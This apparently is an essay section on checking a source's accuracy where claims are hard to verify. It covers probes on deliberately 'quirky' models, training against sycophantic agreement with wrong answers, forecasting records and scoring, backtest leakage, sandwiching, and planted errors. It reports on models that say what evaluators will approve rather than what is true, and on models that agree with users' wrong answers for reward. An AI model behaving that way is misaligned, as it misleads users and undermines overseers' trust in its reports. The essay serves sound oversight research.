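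The theorem allows for training that nearly always produces honest systems, though without a guarantee. Developers could reward what happens inside the system as well as its answers, or widen the training conditions to include those in which the evaluator would have erred. As in the 9 to 1 calculation, training feedback can't change the odds between the two kinds of system, and the theorem doesn't establish what those odds are.

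### Looking for truth inside "quirky" models

One way to judge claims an evaluator can't check is to read the model's beliefs from its internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether a method that finds the truth on checkable cases also finds it on other cases. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, which gave 96 models. Each answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and made systematic errors when "Bob" did. In arithmetic questions with "Bob", for instance, the models called a sum correct if its first digit was one too high.

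The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate whether a statement is true. They trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set, and tested them on Bob's hard questions, the hardest quarter, where the model's own answers were unreliable. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 50%.

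A probe that tracked Bob's errors would have scored about 53% on these questions, and one that tracked the truth as accurately as the models' knowledge allowed would have scored about 87%. The best method scored 79%, recovering about three-quarters of that gap. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89% of the gap. Another detector, trained only on Alice's easy questions, scored 95% on the same kind of scale at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

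This is evidence that probes can keep tracking the truth when they move from easy, checkable cases to harder ones where the model's output is false. But the same riddle arises for the probes. On Alice's questions, the truth and the model's output are the same, so nothing in a probe's training data determined which of them it would learn. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, whereas some on later layers followed the output. The researchers could tell which was which only because they had the answers to Bob's questions. Methods that used no labels, and so could train on every question including Bob's hard ones, did much worse, recovering 15% and 36% of the gap.

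The set-up also favored the probes. The models had learned the facts first, and light further training then taught them to say something else in Bob's presence. When the researchers retrained all of a model's weights instead of just a small add-on, the best method's figure fell from 76% to 69%. A model trained throughout to give convincing answers might represent the truth less distinctly, or not at all.

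### Training across levels of oversight

Another approach is to give the model examples of worse and better evaluators, in the hope that it learns how answers vary with the evaluator's quality and extends the trend. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator to every training example. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training.

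One experiment used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on slanted political writing. Each text had a label giving its slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and no text was neutral. At test time the label was "UNBIASED". On 1,350 new pairs of opposed requests, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, against 49.8% for a model trained on the same texts without labels and 49.4% for one trained with the labels shuffled. The original model, before this training, was even-handed 82.0% of the time, so the labels undid only part of the damage from the slanted texts. The grader was another AI model, closely related to the one that wrote the training texts.

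The other experiment is closer to the persuasion hypothesis. A model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Pointing out a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5 in training, and a label indicated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time the label was 0%, a level the model had never seen. Over nine runs, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. In six runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users much as the original model had.

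These results show that some models can extend a pattern to a stricter evaluator than any they have encountered, but the step was modest. Whenever the reward for agreement was below 1, telling the truth already earned a higher reward, so the training data contained many cases where the strict label accompanied the true answer. The researchers also knew the answer to every sum. With claims that nobody can check, a model told to imagine a perfect evaluator might say what is true, or it might say what people imagine a perfect evaluator would approve. Neither experiment distinguishes these possibilities.

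### Cases where truth and persuasion part

Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, stresses that the riddle about emeralds depends on perfect symmetry between the two pairs of words. Before the date *t*, no emerald anyone examines can be green without being grue. Someone judging a source can already distinguish accuracy from plausibility, because some claims that are convincing but false, or true but hard to believe, can be checked now. The most useful are claims that a slow but decisive test has settled and that people usually get wrong without the test, such as the claim that a program is correct when it looks right but fails on one rare input. Another example is a checked claim that the original checkers turned out to have gotten wrong, since a source that shared their mistake may have been following them.

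Ten claims like these can distinguish the truth hypothesis from the persuasion hypothesis, which 20,000 ordinary checks could not. Suppose the source would get 80% of them right under the truth hypothesis, allowing for their difficulty, and 10% under the persuasion hypothesis. One right answer then raises the odds in favour of the truth hypothesis from 9:1 to 72:1, while one wrong answer lowers them to 2:1. If the source got eight out of ten right, the persuasion hypothesis would be almost certainly false. If it got three right, the odds would be about 8:1 in favour of persuasion, and the expected accuracy on the 800 unchecked claims would fall to about 55%.

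The ten cases can't rule out every rival pattern. A source might be right wherever anyone could check, including experts with slow tests, and merely persuasive elsewhere. Such a source would pass all ten. How seriously to take this possibility depends on whether the source could know which claims are checkable. If it learned from ordinary reviewers who never ran the slow test, it would have had little opportunity to learn which claims the test can settle. If it has encountered such tests before, it may recognise those claims. The best cases are therefore claims that looked uncheckable to the source when it made them, including some that become checkable only later.

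## Waiting for claims to become checkable

A claim that a certain company will go bankrupt within a year can't be checked today but will be easy to check in twelve months. If someone writes it down now, the later check is unusually good evidence of the source's accuracy. When the source made the claim, no reviewer knew the answer and no training data contained it, so the source can't have copied it from a reviewer, and an AI system can't have remembered it. Goldman's eclipse example has the same advantages, but the prediction can't be checked until 2130.

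### Recording predictions

Before anyone knows the answers, whoever runs such a test has to choose the questions, write down what will count as a yes for each one and where they will look to find out, and collect a dated answer to every question. At resolution (the event or date that settles a question), they score all the answers, including the badly wrong ones.

It is hard to write rules for judging whether a forecast came true. Tetlock's research group uses a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if somebody who could see the whole future could answer it without asking what it meant. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) admit in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that some of their questions failed this test, because people could dispute when a country had formally declared itself a nuclear power. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker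 now called Coefficient Giving, found that the information needed to judge an old forecast is sometimes secret or hard to find, and that agencies may have stopped measuring the quantity that was forecast.

Scoring forecasters on every question also requires discouraging them from skipping some. In Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) contests, AI bots forecast real events, and the organisers rank them by total score rather than average score. In spring 2026, two bots had averages good enough for the top five but had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions.

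Most forecasters give probabilities instead of a plain yes or no, and a success rate would treat a 51% forecast the same as a 99% one. The most common way to grade these forecasts is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability given to an event and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### The first questions to resolve

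Suppose 100 of the example source's 800 unchecked claims answer questions of the form "Will this happen within five years?" The source says yes to 40, of which 25 happen, and no to 60, of which 5 happen. If the 30 events are spread evenly over the five years, six happen each year, and the source predicted five of them.

| Scored after | Resolved | Right | "Yes" answers right | "No" answers right |
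|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 1 |
| 4 years | 24 | 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| 5 years | 100 | 80 | 25 of 40 | 55 of 60 |

A question can resolve as yes on any day, but it can resolve as no only when the five years are up. So among questions that resolve early, every "yes" answer is right and every "no" answer is wrong. Someone who checked the record after four years would conclude that the source's "yes" answers are always right, though 15 of the 40 eventually turn out wrong.

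The overall rate after four years, 83%, is close to the final 80% only by coincidence. The early record measures the share of events that the source predicted, not the share of its predictions that come true. A source that said yes to all 100 questions would be right on 24 out of 24 after four years and on 30 out of 100 after five. One that said no to all of them would go from 0 out of 24 to 70 out of 100.

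A prediction that something won't happen by a certain date can be shown wrong before that date but confirmed only once it has passed. In 1997 Tetlock's group asked whether various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years. Pakistan's tests settled its question after one year, but the questions about Brazil and Sweden stayed open until 2022. More recently, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026. Around the middle of the year it judged that the prediction had failed, although on a closer look the case was ambiguous.

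### Scoring before the last question closes

The simplest remedy is to wait until all 100 questions have closed before scoring any of them, which gives the right answer but takes five years.

A second remedy is to set nearer closing dates. If the source also says what will happen within one year, all 100 of those questions can be scored together after a year, six as yes and 94 as no. This gives a fair record of one-year forecasts, which may be a poor guide to five-year ones. A question belongs in the record only if its answer would be known by the time of scoring, whether yes or no.

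The third is to use methods for censored data, which medical researchers developed for trials that end while many patients are still alive. These methods combine the events so far with the length of time each case has been under observation. After one year, 5 of the 40 "yes" questions have come true. If events keep arriving at that pace, 25 will come true by the end, which is correct here because the example assumes an even pace. If instead each open question keeps a one-in-eight chance every year, the expected number is

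40 × (1 − (7/8)⁵) = 19.5.

One year of results can't show which assumption is better. The estimate of 25 also depends on luck, since it would be 15 with three events in the first year and 35 with seven.

Reweighting worked for the routine and specialist claims, but it doesn't work here. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, study hospital models whose predictions have known outcomes for only some patients. In one simulation, easy cases were more likely to have known outcomes, and a model that caught 75% of positive cases seemed to catch 85%. Inverse probability weighting brought the estimate back to 75%. But one year into a five-year prediction, a "no" outcome has no chance of being known, and weighting can't correct for that.

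### Which questions people ask

Even a fully closed cohort contains only questions that somebody thought worth asking and knew how to settle. Question-writers often have to replace what they want to know with something they can observe. Tetlock's group asked whether a country would *officially declare* that it had nuclear weapons, so Israel counted as a no even though, by their account, it already had them. If someone turned the source's drug claim into "Will the regulator add a warning within three years?", the answer would depend on the regulator as well as on the drugs.

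Convenience also affects the mix of subjects. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the prediction market Polymarket favour sport and cryptocurrency prices, while those of Manifold, a similar site, ask many personal questions, such as whether they will go to the gym today. It also reprints a breakdown by ForecastBench's creators of 6,402 questions from their benchmark for AI forecasters. About half (3,220) came from one database of armed conflicts and asked about increases in conflict in particular regions.

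Resolved questions may also provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because one event can affect the answers to many of them. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and each of 100 questions has an 80% chance of a yes if one party wins and 20% if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes that the first party will win says 80% every time, for an expected score of 0.16 if that party wins and 0.52 if it loses. The gambler does worse on average (0.34) but beats the honest forecaster half the time. If there are many contestants, the winner is probably a gambler who guessed right. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted to choosing answers to win rather than to make each one as accurate as possible. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods with different starting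 dates, so that no single election determines the whole result.

### Contests between people and bots

FutureEval applies the procedure fairly strictly. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast events that would resolve between January and May. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them. The organisers then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, and scored the bot team against the professional team. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

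| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The professionals' lead of 0.26 points was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), so the best bots as a team now forecast about as well as a team of very good people. Individually, four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so most bots are much weaker than the best ten.

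Results on ForecastBench are similar. It mixes questions generated from data series, such as share prices, with questions taken from prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people identified as unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. On a preliminary ranking that uses only data questions, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters.

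The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with old forecasts by people who mostly worked alone and hardly updated them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. FutureEval avoids this problem because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

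Neither contest reveals much about long-range accuracy. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved within about five months, and a system joins ForecastBench's preliminary ranking about ten days after submission. Neither organisation's analysis breaks scores down by time to resolution. A judge could treat the results as strong evidence about a bot's forecasts for next month, but much weaker evidence about its forecasts for 2035.

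A source's accuracy can also depend on the subject. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, these forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, and Alexander lists that forecast among their failures. One miss at 5% would prove little, but a run of misses in the same direction is harder to attribute to luck. Some experts, however, see no general problem here.

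### Tests on past events

Waiting is slow, so researchers often run a backtest, in which they give an AI system only the information available at some past date and ask it about events that have happened since. This produces a score immediately but loses the main advantage of a real prediction, which is that nobody knows the answer yet.

Early resolution can also reveal the answer to a test question. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and using the question in 2025 to test a forecaster. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known, it must be no. A forecaster who knows the year of the test can infer this without knowing anything about her health. Danny Halawi and colleagues compiled a set of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and at least 3.8% were of this kind, such as whether Sudan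 would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset the share was at least 10%. Testers can again avoid the problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the time of the test.

Researchers have also had programs write questions from old news articles. News covers what happened far more than what didn't, and in one such dataset even weak classifiers got more than 80% of yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

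Search engines also leak answers, even when the tester restricts the dates. A search limited to January to September 2024 for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Sometimes the leak is only in the ranking. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 brings up pages about American politics, because the engine ranks them using information from after the Capitol riot in 2021.

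A model's training data may include events after its developer's stated cutoff date. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and it responded that it knew of no later meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting that month. The researchers don't count this as proof, because newspapers in October had discussed a November visit and the date could have been a guess. The release date is a safer limit, because a model can't have been trained on events after its release, though developers sometimes add later facts to its standing instructions.

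Several methods reduce the leakage of later information into tests on past questions. FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts, tests agents on 2,386 past questions using a frozen copy of web pages, which stops leaks through search but not through the model's memory. *TimeSPEC*, a method in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), splits a model's reasoning into separate claims and admits only those it can verify as available at the past date, because models are bad at identifying which of their own knowledge is too recent. A live test avoids leaks entirely. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches before kick-off. This test is narrow, since football matches resolve in hours and resemble one another more than most things people want forecast.

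Paleka and colleagues have no proof that these flaws changed any published conclusion. A leak that helps every system equally would raise all the scores without changing the ranking. But a judge who relied on those scores would overestimate how often a given source is right.

### Forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence on how accuracy changes over a long time comes from a small study that Philip Tetlock began in 1988. He asked 13 people, and another 34 in 1997, how likely it was that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also forecast changes to national borders. In 2022 the last of the 25-year questions closed. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with the other forecasters, and both with a formula that always predicted the average rate of change. The formula had an unfair advantage, because it used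 the rate that history went on to produce. These are the Brier scores:

| Years ahead | Nuclear: formula | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: formula | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with time in both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of the growth occurred because more had changed after 25 years, which makes any forecast harder, so comparing people's errors with the formula's is more informative. On borders, people's errors were about a third smaller than the formula's at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth smaller at 25. The nuclear specialists' errors were still half the formula's at 25 years. How long a record stays useful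 therefore depends on the subject, and a source's five-year record on borders would have been a poor guide to its accuracy at 25 years.

The plain success rates would have hidden most of this. If any forecast above 50% counts as a yes and any below as a no, the nuclear specialists were right 96% of the time and the others 94%. Both rates are high because few countries build bombs, so "no" is nearly always correct. Among forecasts above 50%, the specialists were right on 51 of 66 (77%) and the others on 46 of 83 (55%).

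Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the study. Only three countries changed their nuclear status during the period. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers deliberately picked slow-moving subjects that gave people a chance of doing well.

They also asked in 1997 how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The specialists gave lower risks than the others for the first 25 years, and scored better because no one used one. If someone had done so before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others (0.85 against 0.73), so their better record depends on a single event not happening. That record also helps little in choosing between forecasts for dates that haven't yet passed, since the specialists put the risk by 2097 at 40% on average and the others at 42%.

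### Before the answers arrive

A judge who can't wait can still look for forecasts that contradict each other. Suppose a source gives a 70% chance that a law will pass and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. These can't both be right, and they score worse than forecasts of 60% and 40% whether or not the law passes. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, add up to 0.34 if the law passes and 0.74 if it fails, compared with 0.32 and 0.72 for the 60% and 40% forecasts.

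Forecasts for different periods must also be consistent with each other. If the yearly chance of a nuclear war is a steady 1%, independent from year to year, then the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People who add up the years get 100%, and people who stick with their first number get 1%. Tetlock's forecasters fell in between. Their 10- and 25-year answers differed by an average of 8 points from what the formula implied given their 5-year answers, and most who began at 10% or more raised their estimates too slowly. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate, though that is one group in one subject. Language models had trouble with such checks too, and in 2025 Paleka and colleagues described them as not very consistent.

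Failing a consistency check is evidence against a source's accuracy, but passing one is only weak evidence for it. Someone who gave a 30% chance to each of the 100 five-year questions would be perfectly consistent and, since 30 of the events happen, perfectly calibrated, without having any idea which 30 would happen.

Before a question resolves, a source can also be scored against other forecasters' predictions. ForecastBench has used the human crowd's forecast as its standard for open questions. A bot can match that standard by repeating the market price, while a source that knows better than the crowd loses points. If the crowd says 30% and the source has good reason to say 90%, its squared error is 0.36 until the event happens and 0.01 afterwards. This score can't separate the truth hypothesis from the persuasion hypothesis, because a source that says whatever its audience will accept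 does very well when the audience is the standard. Paleka and colleagues suggest showing everyone the crowd's forecast and measuring how much a forecaster improves on it, which requires waiting for the answers.

Comparing forecasters with each other is still useful after the answers are known. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect success rate means nothing if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so the only meaningful benchmark is how other people do on the same questions. This comparison shows which forecaster is better, but not how often that forecaster is right about anything else.

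### Claims that never resolve

Some claims about the future can't be checked even after a long wait. If a source says that a drug would cut deaths if the government approved it, and the government doesn't approve it, no outcome will show whether the source was right. Alexander describes an early test by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year before his article, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones. Judging the systems by a good record on ordinary questions would therefore have overestimated their accuracy on conditional ones.

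Causal claims are even harder to check than conditional ones, because they don't resolve even when the condition comes true. If one party wins an election and the economy then shrinks, the party may have caused the slump, or it may have won because a slump was already coming. Nobody can rerun the year with the other result. The institute's researchers are working around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can load a saved position, change one thing and play on, so they can score causal forecasts directly. Whether skill in the game carries over to real economies is also unchecked, but Alexander hopes that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting will be similar in both.

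Waiting can show whether an event happens without showing how probable it was. For example, Tetlock and colleagues note that no amount of waiting will show whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5%, and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller.

Acting on a forecast can make it impossible to check. Corbin and colleagues simulated a hospital program that advises doctors to skip laboratory tests whose results it can predict. When doctors follow the advice, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The program could then be graded only on the doubtful cases, so its measured performance fell by up to 20% although the program hadn't changed. They propose withholding the advice at random in, say, one case in twenty. Doctors then order some of the tests they would have skipped, and counting each of those results twenty times corrects the estimate.

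## Building checkable tasks as hard as the uncheckable ones

When claims never resolve, or resolve too late to be useful, a tester can still learn how a source does on similar claims by giving it matched tasks. These tasks have known answers and are as hard as the uncheckable tasks they stand in for, and hard in the same ways. Matched tasks would help most with the 420 unchecked claims about unfamiliar specialist topics, because the estimate that half of those are right depends on only ten checked claims.

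The tester first describes what makes the target claims hard, then builds tasks with known answers and tests whether the tasks match that description. Finally, the tester mixes the tasks into the source's ordinary work so that the source can't tell a test from real use.

### What makes the target claims hard

The tester can draw 30 target claims at random and ask several experts to estimate four features of each: how long an expert needs to reach an answer, how many steps the reasoning takes, how often experts disagree, and how new the question is. The experts can estimate these without knowing whether the claims are right.

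Expert time alone isn't enough to show that two tasks are equally hard. Both may take an expert eight hours, one because it has a hundred routine steps and the other because it needs a single new idea. A source that gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches its mistakes will finish a ten-step task correctly about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. That calculation doesn't help predict whether the source will complete the task that needs a new idea.

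Tasks that are hard for people may also not be hard for an AI system. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model GPT-5-mini with groups of non-experts on the same questions. On a set about spotting deception, the people's majority answer was right 83% of the time and the model's answer 82%. On BIG-Bench, a broad collection of test questions, the figures were 30% and 62%, so accuracy fell much more for the people than for the model. So if the source is a model, the tester should also record features that affect a model's accuracy, such as how many texts in the training data discuss the subject.

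Suppose the experts' estimates come out like this, with 60 matched tasks in the last column.

| | 420 target claims | 10 checked claims | 60 matched tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours to reach an answer (median) | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| Steps in the reasoning (median) | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Pairs of experts who disagree | 30% | 5% | 27% |
| Texts on the exact subject (median) | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The ten checked claims were much easier than the 420 they represented, so their 50% success rate is probably too high for the rest.

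### Answers that somebody really knows

Agreement among experts doesn't establish the right answer. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 specialists in website design to predict the results of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors to see which does better. The specialists were right 48.5% of the time, and a majority vote of all 15 got 24 of the 50 right. Pooling their opinions didn't help because they made the same mistakes. An answer key based on their majority vote would have marked a perfect forecaster wrong about half the time. Where possible, the answers to matched tasks should therefore come from an experiment, a proof or some other check that doesn't depend on opinion.

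### Tasks that experts can judge and the tester can't

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, which Cotra calls "sandwiching". The less skilled group tries to get good answers out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge the results. For instance, people without medical training might try to get sound health advice from a model, and doctors would then grade it. The less skilled group is like a reader who can't check a source's claims, but here the experts can check them.

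*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment of this kind. It used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from QuALITY, a test about short stories. Participants had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

| | People alone | Model alone | People with the model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
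| MMLU | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| Stories | 49% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

The expert figures are published estimates, and for the stories the "experts" are readers without a time limit. People who could question the model did better than people alone or the model alone, but they were overconfident. On the MMLU questions where the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time.

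The experiment was easier than judging a real source because Bowman and colleagues told participants the right answer after each question, which let them learn when to trust the model. They also left out one of the five participants on each of the two tasks, because these two people did very well unaided (84% and 89%).

Later work is less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the MMLU data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. One explanation is that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted what the model said, a strategy that is useless for questions nobody knows the answer to. In their own experiment, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was right 75% of the time. Participants'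 accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to it, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but made no significant difference overall.

Xu and colleagues found similar results with a newer model. Choosing whichever answer was given with more confidence, the model's or the people's, gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The people were right and the model wrong in only 8.9% of cases. On a set of questions where the model was least sure, showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own. Their accuracy rose 17 points on questions the model got right but only 5 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

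These results matter to anyone who judges a source by questioning it, because the questioner's approval depends mostly on what the source says. Sandwiching lets a tester measure how misleading that approval is. If non-experts approve 90% of a source's answers and experts find 70% are right, the approval rate overstates accuracy by 20 points. The gap might be larger on claims that no expert can judge, and it is unlikely to be zero.

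Sometimes no single expert can judge a whole task but several can each judge part of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses "complementary labels", which say that a particular answer is wrong without saying which is right. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Suppose each question has K possible answers and an expert rules out one wrong answer, with every wrong answer equally likely to be the one ruled out. If the source gives the ruled-out answer on a share q of the questions, its accuracy is

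1 − (K − 1)q.

If experts rule out one of four possible answers to each question, and a source gives the ruled-out answer 5% of the time, its estimated error rate is 15%. This estimate is less precise than one from full answers, because it is based on only a third of the source's errors. It is also too low if experts mostly rule out answers that no sensible source would give.

Sandwiching stops working when nobody knows more than the source. Leike (2024) argues in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this will eventually happen with AI, as we run out of better experts to hire.

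### Research finished after a model's training ended

A scientific study that ended last month has a known result, but a model whose training data stopped earlier can't have read it. The study's question was also open when the researchers began, so it resembles the unchecked claims more than an exam question does.

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, built 405 tasks from studies in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 31, 2025. Each task describes an experiment and asks for the outcome. Fifteen models, including the leading ones of late 2025, got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. The experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however they rated an outcome's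 predictability or their own confidence. A tester could therefore not have used the models' ratings to decide which tasks were equally hard for them.

The tasks cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert work, or about 18 hours each. They also go out of date quickly, because the next generation of models may have been trained on the studies. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing older, weaker models, because much more finished research postdates their training. They also suggest giving an AI agent the notes, code and meeting records from the first part of a finished project, then comparing its continuation with what the researchers did.

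Using published findings to stand in for the 420 target claims also creates a selection problem. Studies that fail to reach an answer seldom appear in journals, so the test leaves out most of the questions that researchers tried and abandoned.

### Errors planted in good work

If a source's job is to find faults, as with an auditor or a code reviewer, a tester can insert known faults into good work and count how many the source finds. Testers can also use planted faults to measure how reliably people check a source's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people each did six programming tasks with an AI agent, and two of each person's tasks contained a defect that caused no obvious failure. Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). People who rated themselves good at Python did better, but people who often used AI agents did not. A reviewer's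 approval of code like this would have been weak evidence that the code worked.

The share of planted errors that reviewers find can be used to estimate how many real ones they miss:

real errors ≈ real errors found × (errors planted ÷ planted errors found).

The model that reviewers had trained made 65 errors per thousand claims, and the reviewers noticed 15 of them. If a tester plants 40 errors and the reviewers find 30, the formula gives 15 × 40/30 = 20 errors, less than a third of the true number. The estimate is low because reviewers usually notice the kind of error that was planted, and training has removed most of the model's own errors of that kind. If the planted errors had been like the ones the model still makes, the reviewers would have found about 9 of the 40, and the formula would have given 67.

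So the planted errors have to be realistic, which Leike describes as quite difficult to achieve. OpenAI trained a model to criticise code using bugs that people had inserted on purpose, and it became much better at finding inserted bugs. The researchers then had people judge code that another model had written, some of which failed its tests. People judged slightly more accurately when they had the trained model's criticisms, but the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

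### Solutions that people keep private

The best way to keep a source from seeing an answer in advance is to leave the answer unpublished. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own mathematical research in February and kept the answers encrypted for a short time while anyone could try the problems.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which was a proper test. Mathematicians contributed ten problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and recorded in advance how hard they thought each problem was, for example by how long it had taken them. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, for up to 24 hours with no human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. At least one system solved seven of the ten problems.

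The description of a hard task should include novelty, because the systems did best on problems resembling something already in the literature. Three of them solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar case. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. Referees also reported that the solutions were often meticulous about routine steps and vague about the hardest ones, so a grader who checked random steps would have been too generous.

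The organisers had tried the candidate problems on several models beforehand and dropped two that followed quickly from existing results. None of the models had solved any of the remaining ten. This filtering was sensible for a test of new mathematics, but it made the test problems harder than those mathematicians typically meet. A tester who wants to know how often a source is right on the 420 target claims should filter out easy tasks only if the target claims contain no easy ones.

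In the third round, in October, First Proof (2026) reported that the best system solved nine of ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used on its own, solved seven. In the second round, an earlier version of the best system had solved seven and OpenAI's older ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved five. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), wrong solutions in this round could lose points, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero for correctness. This distinction matters for a track record because a source that solves three problems and leaves seven blank has made three claims, all right, whereas one that solves three and submits seven false proofs is right 30% of the time.

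### Testing the match

The table shows that the 60 matched tasks resemble the target claims in the features the tester thought to record. Two further tests don't require knowing whether the target claims are right.

The simpler one is to mix the tasks with target claims, remove anything that identifies them, and ask experts to guess which are which. If the experts do better than chance, their reasons will often reveal a difference the tester missed. The classifier for telling checked claims from unchecked ones by their text can do the same job with more examples.

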